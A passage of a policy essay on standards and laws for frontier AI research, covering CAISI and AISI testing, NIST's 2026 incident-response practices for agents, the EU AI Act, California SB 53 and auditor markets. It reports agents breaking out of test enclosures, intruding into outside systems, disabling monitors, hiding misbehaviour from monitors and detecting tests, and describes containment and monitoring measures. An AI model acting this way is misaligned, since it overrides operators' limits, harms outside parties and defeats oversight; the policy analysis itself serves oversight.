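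An institute can also keep test questions secret so that the answers don't end up in models' training data, as those for SWE-bench Verified did. In July 2026 NIST launched a testbed that measures models on sequestered data, which NIST withholds from developers. A company could keep a test secret too, but its rivals would have little reason to trust the results.

Keeping test questions secret is difficult in practice. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to read the questions as they arrive. If the institute runs the model, the developer has to hand over the model, its most valuable property. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined in March on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

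### Testing models from rival developers

Several developers have let CAISI test unreleased models, which they would be unlikely to give to a competitor. CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

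Developers often reduce or remove the safeguards on models they supply for government testing, because evaluators can learn little about whether a model could carry out a cyberattack if it refuses to help with one. Specialists from other parts of government can join the tests through a taskforce on AI and national security, which included more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

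The work has improved some products. CAISI and AISI found security problems in systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, and NIST reports that both companies then described their improvements. Experience with several developers' models may be more useful for standards. A company's own evaluators mostly see one family of models, so they may not notice that a test works badly on other models.

But these evaluations mainly test what a model can do, especially where national security is at stake. They could inform a standard for research methods, but they provide much less information about research conduct, such as whether a laboratory isolates the computers it uses for its own tests.

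### Drafts for the standards organisations

NIST has also tried to speed up the development of formal standards. In March 2025 it announced a pilot project to write "zero drafts", which it describes as preliminary standards that are as thorough as possible. NIST chooses a topic, publishes an outline and then a draft, and collects comments along the way. It then submits the text to a standards organisation, whose experts can start from a nearly complete draft. People who can't spend hundreds of hours on a committee can still comment on the draft.

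The first full draft covers public documentation for AI models and datasets. NIST released it in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). The release came sixteen months after the announcement, and the formal process had not yet begun. A zero draft may save a committee time later, but the pilot has not yet shown that the whole process is faster.

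The second draft will cover AI testing and evaluation. NIST plans a general framework that does not focus on specific test methods. It wanted topics with an established body of science. This is a sensible precaution against standardising too early, but it makes a draft on oversight experiments unlikely for now. A draft on how to report such experiments would be more realistic.

NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, sets out a separate programme on AI agents with three kinds of work: supporting industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, developing open-source protocols, and researching agents' security and identity. For example, an online shop may need to know which customer an agent represents and whether that customer has authorised a purchase. Shops and developers would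 both gain from a common way to check, so this is largely a network standard for products on sale. Industry would probably write some of these standards anyway.

CAISI had already asked the public about agent security in January. *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that it wanted comments on threats, technical controls, assessment methods, deployment safeguards and research priorities. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new security threats and that these threats discourage adoption. Commenters also thought familiar cybersecurity principles still applied but needed adapting. They wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote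 standards.

These answers fit the argument about customer demand, because a security problem that reduces sales gives industry a reason to want a standard. Cihon himself co-wrote the summary.

### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* with the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance is the closest thing yet to the research-conduct standard that Cihon imagined. It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents on long tasks with limited human supervision.

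The work began before the incidents of summer 2026. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan asked NIST to include AI in established guidance on incident response. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that more than 400 people attended a workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. NIST staff, including Cihon, presented plans for new guidance there. The later incidents presumably made the task more urgent.

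NIST received feedback on the text from members of its AI consortium's Task Group 8, which deals with agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the group as a forum for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. NIST therefore consulted the people who know most about these experiments, but many of them probably work for companies that would bear the cost of stricter rules. CAISI also drew on its own experience of testing frontier models securely.

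The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator has set. For example, it would be a control incident if a developer asked an agent to look for weaknesses in a test server and the agent instead guessed the password to another company's server and logged in. If a firewall happened to block the login, the attempt would probably be a near miss, which the guidance also covers. If an outsider had hidden instructions in a web page telling the agent to log in, the agencies would treat the action as instructed, so it would not count as a control incident.

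An agent that disabled its own monitor on a sealed computer could cause a control incident even if it harmed nobody outside the company. The definition therefore covers dangerous behaviour that would never damage a company's reputation because nobody outside would hear of it.

The ten practices fall into five stages. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains them in turn, and the table lists some measures for each stage.

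| Stage | Practices | Examples of recommended measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Give agents only the access their task needs; allow connections only to listed addresses; hold drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring<br>4. Checking and protecting the monitors | Watch agents' reasoning, outputs and network traffic; keep agents away from the logs; plant decoys that reveal an escape |
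| Respond | 5. Evidence<br>6. Shutdown | Save the model and tamper-resistant logs; stop the affected agents and pause similar ones; cancel any passwords they used |
| Recover | 7. Stronger containment before restarting | Rebuild from a version known to be sound; replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties<br>9. Government<br>10. The public | Tell organisations whose systems an agent entered; share near misses with CAISI and the NSA; publish details where appropriate |

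Much of this is ordinary cybersecurity, and the agencies link many of the measures to items in NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework. The main difference is that they tell developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit weak points in their enclosure, and recommend treating an agent's output as a possible attack on the system that monitors it. When an AI model helps to investigate an incident, a person and a model from a different family should both check the important facts.

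Training creates a problem that conventional incident response doesn't have. Suppose an agent learns to fetch answers from a forbidden website, and the developer penalises it whenever a monitor catches it. The agent may stop, or it may learn to do the same thing where the monitor can't see. The agencies therefore ask for "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the original behaviour nor makes later misbehaviour harder to detect. Nobody has a proven way to guarantee this, so this part of the guidance depends on unfinished oversight research.

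The agencies also recommend a structured risk assessment before a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, though one assessment can cover several runs. They say work should start only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. This process is much like Cihon's checklist.

The guidance is a research-conduct standard because it applies whether or not a developer ever sells the system. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA said the guidance was particularly for agents that have not yet been deployed, including those with reduced safeguards, and for other high-risk systems that are not public. It is less formal than an ISO standard, since no national members voted on it. But three public agencies have now written rules for containing AI systems under test, which the main AI committees had not done by June 2026.

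This supports Cihon's view that standards with little connection to product sales need outside intervention. It also suggests that immature science was not the main obstacle to containment rules, since the agencies could take most of the measures from existing computer security. They published the text five months after the workshop, while a formal standard usually takes at least eighteen months.

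### What the guidance leaves to the developer

The ten practices are voluntary, and a developer that adopts them still has a lot of discretion. The agencies don't specify the amount of computing power or the test score at which an agent counts as "highly capable". They also ask each developer to write its own criteria for how severe an incident is, and list severity scores as a subject for future work.

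Two laboratories could claim to follow the guidance yet respond differently if an agent under test sent 20 unauthorised requests to an outside database. One might class this as serious, shut down every similar agent and inform the government, while the other might class it as minor and continue the test.

The company also decides whether to start or restart a run. Its leaders may understand the danger well, but they are accountable for falling behind competitors. The agencies recommend independent outside auditors to assess the company's controls and its ability to detect incidents. As with the White House accord, the value of such an audit depends on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor is allowed to see.

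TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, also criticises the guidance for focusing mainly on organisations that train and test agents, although about half of the incidents disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. The article recommends that potential victims monitor the accounts and access tokens that agents use, because they control those records and the agents do not. A security company has a commercial interest in such advice, but the advice is sound, because a victim may have to rely on its own records for months. According to the article, OpenAI told Australia about its agents' intrusion 84 days after it happened.

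The criticism is slightly unfair to the agencies, which do ask developers to notify affected organisations and set up a channel for outside reports. But notice is voluntary, so a developer could still take another 84 days to give it.

The guidance may gain some force without a new law, although legislators could also make it compulsory. National Law Review expects the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires, and the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. A developer that skipped the recommended risk assessment would then find it harder to defend against a negligence claim.

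MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response and is considering a section on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. NIST will also study how organisations should log what AI systems do and share evidence about incidents. Common logging rules would also help oversight researchers, who often need to reconstruct what an agent did and why.

### Britain's larger institute

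AISI does similar work with much more money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI has about $15 million this year: $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan that covers two years. It also reports that AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. These figures imply that AISI has a budget of a little under $90 million and more money per employee, which can pay for computing time and for research elsewhere.

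In 2024 AISI released Inspect, a free software package for testing AI models, which is one of its main contributions to common methods. A researcher supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for presenting them to the model and a rule for scoring the results. Another team can then run the same code on a different model, so differences in the results are less likely to come from differences in method. The American organization METR moved its time-horizon tests to Inspect in January 2026. If enough other evaluators do the same, Inspect could become a standard without a committee, as PyTorch did. Researchers would still write their own scoring rules, so Inspect wouldn't settle how to score a model that cheats.

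AISI also funds outside researchers. In July 2025 it announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control. Its partners included other governments, charities and AI companies. Public money is especially useful here because customer demand for such research is weak. Grants can improve control methods, but they can't make a frontier developer use them.

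The two institutes' achievements are difficult to compare. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. That is a fair sign of AISI's usefulness, but it may understate CAISI's, since some of CAISI's testing happens in classified settings.

### From national institutes to international standards

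In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* (2024), Kristina Fort argues that AI safety institutes are well placed to help write international standards because they have technical staff, a mandate to work with other countries, and enough standing to bring the people concerned together. She considers three groups that could write the standards: the governments that signed a declaration on AI safety in Seoul in May 2024, a group that also includes China, and a process open to every country. She thinks all three could operate side by side, with the institutes keeping them consistent.

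An international network of institutes first met in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as members. Its most concrete early work was joint testing. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 together and found that seemingly minor differences in method could affect the results. Later joint tests covered more languages and then AI agents. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

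Joint testing is good preparation for a research-method standard because it shows which details a standard would have to specify. But it is not yet a standard, and none of the institutes is on ISO's list of liaison organisations for SC 42. So Fort's proposal still seems more like a plan than a description of how international standards are made. NIST's zero drafts are a more direct route to international standards, though they start with topics chosen by one country.

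### The limits of working by consent

CAISI also depends on the support of the administration it serves. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the centre was only peripherally involved when the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments.

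The ban on publication matters most for standards. Other researchers can't check or reuse a method without seeing how it performed, so public money may produce knowledge that only a few officials and companies can use. Four months later the centre helped write the October practices, so the administration evidently still wanted its technical advice, but writing guidance gave the centre no say over whether a particular model was safe enough to release.

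One bill in Congress would establish CAISI in law and raise its funding to $20 million, while a more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million. A legal basis would make the centre harder to sideline. Neither sum is large compared with what frontier developers spend, and Transformer notes that more money alone would not oblige anyone to listen to the centre.

Defenders of the voluntary arrangement can reasonably reply that a developer takes a considerable risk when it gives an evaluator an unreleased model without safeguards, and that its lawyers would probably object if the evaluator could use the findings to punish it. INPO kept its reports confidential for a similar reason. Developers frequently give CAISI such models, which is some evidence that the approach works.

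AI developers cooperate with CAISI voluntarily, but that isn't evidence that they would refuse to work with an institute that had legal powers. Nuclear utilities cooperated with INPO while a regulator inspected the same plants, and drug companies give the FDA their original records because they can't sell a drug otherwise. When cooperation is voluntary, a developer can also choose what to share. It can give CAISI every model it builds and still run its own experiments on badly isolated computers.

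## What can regulators require before anything is sold?

A regulator can compel a developer to disclose what happens in its laboratory, but only if the developer's legal duties begin early enough. Suppose a developer starts training a model in January, starts using it internally in April and releases it in September. A law that applies only from release would leave eight months of training, testing and internal deployment to the developer's judgment. The law would not apply at all to a model that the developer never released.

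### Where the European duties begin

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is mainly a law about products, and two of its provisions exclude research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development until a system or model goes on the market or into service. A university's program for predicting protein shapes could therefore stay exempt indefinitely, whereas a company's chatbot loses its exemption on release. Article 2(8) does not exempt tests in real-world conditions, such as trying a hiring tool on actual job applicants.

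The Act can apply to a system that is not sold, because putting a system into service includes using it oneself. A company that built an AI system to rank its own job applicants would have to meet the rules for high-risk systems. But those rules cover uses such as hiring, education and credit, so an agent that writes code or runs experiments inside a laboratory would not normally count as high-risk, however capable it was.

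The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must evaluate such a model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Article 55 expressly includes risks from developing the model. The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the provider learns that it will, which may be before training ends.

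A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a developer writes a risk framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. It then runs quick evaluations at points chosen in advance, such as after a given amount of training, and makes a full assessment before release. Loss of human control is one of four risks that every signatory must consider. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

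The Code therefore covers training, but only for models intended for the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Its preamble also excludes purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that trained a model only to speed up its own research could argue that the duties never applied. The Commission might reply that the research was essential to the developer's products, but it would have to win that argument before it could enforce the duties.

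### What postponement did to demand

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust but gives no figures. Harmonised standards are therefore valuable, because a system that meets one is presumed to conform to the requirements it covers. The Act offers the same presumption for general-purpose models, but the Commission's request to the European standards bodies concerned high-risk systems. Signing the Code of Practice helps a provider of general-purpose models show that it complies, but does not give it the presumption.

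Most duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026, before the delayed European standards were ready. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, as the National Law Review reported that month. A company that sells hiring software now has 16 more months before it needs the standards.

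The postponement probably weakened immediate demand from companies that had been preparing for 2026. The loss may be small, because the old deadline would have created demand for texts that companies could not yet use. It could grow if companies expect another postponement and stop sending experts to the committees. The postponement affects research even less, because the rules apply to finished systems. The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models in place, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

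### California starts with the training run

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies well before a model is sold. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, even if it never finishes training the model or sells it.

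*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines catastrophic risk broadly, covering a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model where this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a framework for managing such risks. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

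Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The Legislature exempted these summaries from public records requests. They are a little like the confidential reports of INPO, the nuclear operators' inspection body, except that the developer writes the assessment itself. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, which gives the state another source of information about work that outsiders cannot see.

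The law is much weaker on incidents. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes a high threshold for what counts, with examples such as deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has come about. A model that deceives its developer to subvert safety controls can also qualify. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents injured nobody, so the law probably did not require a report. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to consider adding loss-of-control incidents like this one to the reporting rules, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

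SB 53 is a compromise that followed Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that SB 53 leaves out the audit requirement. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change key definitions by regulation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but in the final version the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change them. The attorney general can still seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

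### The other states and Washington

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to an April 2026 article on Mondaq, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. These audits could cover internal deployment to the extent that the developer's own duties do, but not a training precaution that neither the law nor the developer's framework mentions.

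California instead regulated the auditors, through two laws Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law to register from 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. SB 813 creates a higher, optional tier of independent verification organisations, which the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risk. Newsom later brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.

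The federal government has relied on voluntary agreement. In June 2026 President Trump signed executive order 14409, which set up a classified benchmark for how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Because the benchmark is secret, it can't become a shared research method. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says that developers who take part give the government up to 30 days with the most capable models before releasing them to chosen partners. The NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The article recommends that federally funded research centres check the assessments, because otherwise nobody outside the government can catch mistakes.

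Stan (2026) reports in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that by July the government was negotiating wider voluntary standards for how companies release models. The White House accord followed in September, also without penalties. Neither the accord nor the June order gives a regulator power to stop a training run.

| Law or order | When it starts to apply | Training and testing | Internal deployment |
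|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Sale or first use | Mostly exempt, except real-world tests | Covered if the use is high-risk |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | During development, for models on their way to market | Risk assessment and evaluations | Largely exempt if purely internal |
| SB 53 (California) | Start of a very large training run | Developer sets its own precautions; must report the gravest incidents | Covered, with regular summaries to the state |
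| RAISE Act (New York) | 2027 | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Annual audits from 2028 | Within the duties an auditor checks | Within the duties an auditor checks |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | When someone offers or carries out an audit | Only if the developer seeks an audit | Only if the developer seeks an audit |
| EO 14409 (federal) | Before release, if the developer agrees | Tests of cyber ability only | Not covered |

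### A law that refers to missing standards

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework, but does not specify which standards. Before the bill passed, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' disclosures.

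California's approach was deliberate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote after Newsom's 2024 veto, recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which developers design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and the government checks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, presents the law as a way to learn about AI risks before writing stricter rules.

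Singer and colleagues could draw on documented incidents from the year since SB 53 passed. Models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission, which had previously been hypothetical risks. They call the law a critical first step, but conclude that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They also treat the amount of detail in developers' frameworks as an open question. These gaps are substantial because the law's main purpose is to produce evidence.

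The study's conclusions deserve some weight because several of its writers know the system well, but this also makes them less impartial. One has since joined the California office that receives the reports, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now works for Anthropic. The law had also been in force for only ten months, too short a time to judge whether it made any laboratory safer.

Without an agreed standard, requiring laboratories to describe their approach achieves fairly little. Suppose one laboratory states that it tests agents only on isolated computers and lets an outside team try to break out every month. Another states that it follows industry best practice and reviews its controls regularly. Both have described an approach, and the state has no agreed text it can use to show that the second is inadequate. An auditor could check whether each laboratory had done what it promised,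 but would have to use their own judgment about whether the promise was good enough.

SB 53's disclosure duty may still give voluntary texts some force once they exist. A developer that ignored the October 2026 practices from NIST and its partner agencies could struggle to explain publicly how it takes account of national standards and best practice. But it could also argue that voluntary guidance is not a national standard, and nothing in the law obliges it to adopt the practices. The law probably encourages developers to want a recognised standard to cite, but it gives them much less reason to want a strict one.

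### Markets for regulation

The idea for California's verification organisations comes partly from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), which suggested that governments create a market in which private regulators compete to oversee AI companies. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time, and Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar.

Under their proposal, the government first sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators, which each develop their own rules and technology for achieving that outcome. Every AI company must hire one of these regulators, but can choose which one and can switch. The private regulators can demand data, impose fines and require changes. The government tests their results and can revoke their licences.

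Private regulators would compete on cost and convenience, while the government held them all to the same outcome. The proposal differs from self-regulation because the government sets the goal, and from ordinary regulation because the private regulators choose the method. Clark and Hadfield thought the prospect of profit would attract engineers and investment that governments could not. For example, a safety team might leave an AI company and sell its methods to the whole industry.

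Clark and Hadfield also saw how the market could fail. If only two or three companies build a type of AI, there may be too little work for several regulators, and frontier AI may well have this problem. A regulator that depends on its clients for income might also help them cheat. Clark and Hadfield compare this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which bond issuers paid to rate their bonds.

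A government can count car accidents, but a research laboratory may run dangerous experiments for years without an accident. Its record would then look the same as that of a laboratory that had run none. The government would need to set outcomes that are measurable before a disaster, such as how often an outside team breaks out of the test environment.

### When private regulators stay strict

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study how a government should pay private regulators. In its model, a regulator chooses between strict and lax oversight. Strict oversight costs 1 unit more but has a 60 per cent chance of detecting an unsafe company, while lax oversight detects nothing. Companies can see which kind of regulator they face, and a "cautious cheat" is a company that behaves safely only under a strict one.

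One payment scheme is a bounty, which the government pays only when a regulator catches an unsafe company. Under the other, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, the government pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that miss unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2, the regulator's net return is as follows.

| How companies behave | Bounty, strict | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, strict | Vigilant, lax |
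|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a strict regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most. Under the bounty, a strict regulator deters companies from cutting corners, so it catches nobody and earns nothing for its effort. It does better by becoming lax, and then the companies cut corners again. A larger bounty doesn't help, because there is still nobody to catch. Under the vigilant scheme, the regulator keeps its payment only if it stays strict.

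The general condition for strictness to pay in that case is:

g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²)

Here *g* is the government's payment, r_l and r_h are the profits of a lax and a strict regulator without it, and p_l is the lax regulator's chance of detecting unsafe behaviour. With the figures above, *g* must be more than 1. If lax regulators caught half of all unsafe behaviour, the payment would have to exceed about 1.33, because they would sometimes keep it.

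The vigilant scheme has weaknesses too. Regulators can become complacent, because a lax regulator earns 1.2 and a strict one only 0.2 when companies are always safe. Stricter regulators sometimes slow companies down when the risk is too low to justify the delay. Bova and colleagues found that a regulatory market balanced these drawbacks better than direct government regulation in their model, and that a moderate payment limited unnecessary delays.

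The model also assumes that the government always discovers what a lax regulator missed. If it discovered only half the cases, a lax regulator facing cautious cheats would keep 0.6 on average, more than the strict regulator's 0.2. The payment would then have to exceed 2. A government therefore needs its own evaluators to make the scheme work, and it may seldom discover the truth about research inside a laboratory.

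### How SB 813 compares

An early version of SB 813 was closer to the original proposal. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a state commission that would have written a minimum standard and an advanced safety standard. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates no such commission. It instead requires a state agency to consider existing standards when deciding which auditors qualify.

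The enacted law also does not require developers to hire a verification organisation, although a regulatory market depends on compulsory demand. One incentive to hire one is that a court may consider an audit as evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system, although the audit does not settle the case. A developer with a good safety record might buy an audit for that reason, but a careless one could decide that a critical report would do it more harm in court than having no report.

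SB 813 addresses some conflicts of interest. A developer may pay its auditor at market rates but may not make the payment depend on the result. The state must also set up procedures for withdrawing the status of an organisation that is incompetent or no longer independent. This resembles a vigilant incentive, since an organisation that misses a danger could lose future business. But the incentive works only if the state notices the failure and developers value the status. The criteria also refer to assessing a system or model "in operation", which fits internal deployment better than a training run.

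In November 2026 an expert panel that included Hadfield proposed going much further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed organisations would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could also order an emergency shutdown, subject to later court review. The proposal is not binding unless the legislature acts.

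The panel also suggested that the state might assign auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a state hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with laboratories so that they will be invited back (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Assignment would relieve that pressure, but it would also remove the competition for clients that Clark and Hadfield wanted. That competition may have little value anyway, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

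### Do regulators know enough?

Developers understand their own models better than any official, so a regulator may demand the wrong precautions. Clark and Hadfield illustrate this gap by comparing spending in 2017, when Alphabet spent $16.5 billion on research and development and the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion. They also mention carmakers whose software detected emissions tests and adjusted the car to pass. AI models can detect tests too, so test results could mislead a regulator even when the developer is honest.

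This is a good reason to hire experts and demand records, but a weaker reason to leave the decision to developers. A regulator can check that test computers are isolated, or that somebody independent can stop a run, without knowing how to train a model. Some developers accept that rules need to be compulsory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom the Assembly committee quotes, called in June 2026 for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, with power to block a model's release. Anthropic would gain if its rivals had to bear costs it already bears, but this doesn't make the argument wrong. However, his proposal concerns release, and would do less about experiments on models that developers use only internally.

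The objection is much stronger for oversight research, where researchers don't yet agree on a test that an official could require. Mandates there should probably cover only registering experiments and reporting results.

### Would rules freeze current practice?

A detailed rule can fall behind the technology it governs, as NIH's first rules for recombinant DNA did. If a law required today's best method of isolating an AI agent, laboratories might have to keep using that method after agents had learned to defeat it.

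SB 53 avoids this by letting each developer write its own framework and review it every year. The Department of Technology must also recommend updates to the law annually, taking account of international standards (California Governor's Office, 2025). The drawback is that a developer can weaken its own rules. It must publish any major change and the reasons for it, but the state sets no minimum standard for the framework.

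As a compromise, the legislature could write the management duties into law, since they become outdated slowly, and let an agency update the list of acceptable tests. Roberts and Ziosi suggested a similar split for standards. Good Laboratory Practice has lasted for decades partly because it focuses on management duties. The agency would need a deadline for each review, because without one a flexible rule can become as outdated as a rigid one.

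### Who bears the cost?

Large companies can afford audits and reports more easily than small ones. A $2 million audit would cost 0.4 per cent of revenue for a developer with $500 million a year, but 20 per cent for one with $10 million. Legislators have mostly responded by exempting developers or models below set thresholds. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that SB 53's thresholds are meant to spare smaller companies and less capable models. Hardly any academic project comes near the law's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and the AI Act exempts models used only for scientific research.

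SB 53's revenue threshold also leaves a gap. A start-up that had raised $5 billion from investors but sold nothing would not be a large frontier developer under the law, however big its models, unless an affiliated company had the revenue. It would have to report critical incidents but not publish a framework or send the state summaries of internal risks. So although the law applies from training onward, some of its requirements still depend on sales. A threshold based on spending on computing power would fit research better.

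Rules for auditors could also burden academics. AB 1405's registration rule applies to anyone who carries out a covered audit, and SB 813's definition of an auditor includes academic institutions and non-profits. A university group that occasionally examines a company's controls would need to register, pay a fee and keep records for ten years. The legislature could reduce this burden by waiving the fee for small non-profit auditors without relaxing the rules on independence.

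### Could developers move away?

A developer can't easily escape a product rule by moving, because the rule applies to anyone who sells in that market. The AI Act, for example, applies to a company anywhere in the world that puts a model on the European market. Controlling market access becomes less effective as a practice gets further from a sale, so it works less well for research. A company could run its riskiest experiments in a country with no rules and bring back only the finished model, or the knowledge it gained.

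Moving also has drawbacks. Some of the largest AI companies are based in California, and their staff, offices and investors are hard to relocate. Similar laws in other states reduce the benefit of leaving. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. But a duty to publish is a small burden, so companies' tolerance of it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a duty to delay a training run.

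Before a developer sells a product, a government could require evidence that the developer followed a conduct standard throughout training, wherever the work took place, much as drug regulators ask how a foreign laboratory ran its tests. Developers would then gain less by moving their research abroad. The requirement would not cover a model that a company kept abroad for its own use. To regulate such a model, governments would need an agreement with the country where the computers were, or some control over the supply of computing power.

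American states face a more immediate obstacle in federal policy. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that discouraged state regulation of AI in favour of a uniform national policy. The order cannot repeal state laws by itself, but Congress could override them. If Congress replaced them with a federal duty that began only at release, developers would have less paperwork, but California would lose its regular reports on models that nobody outside the company has used.
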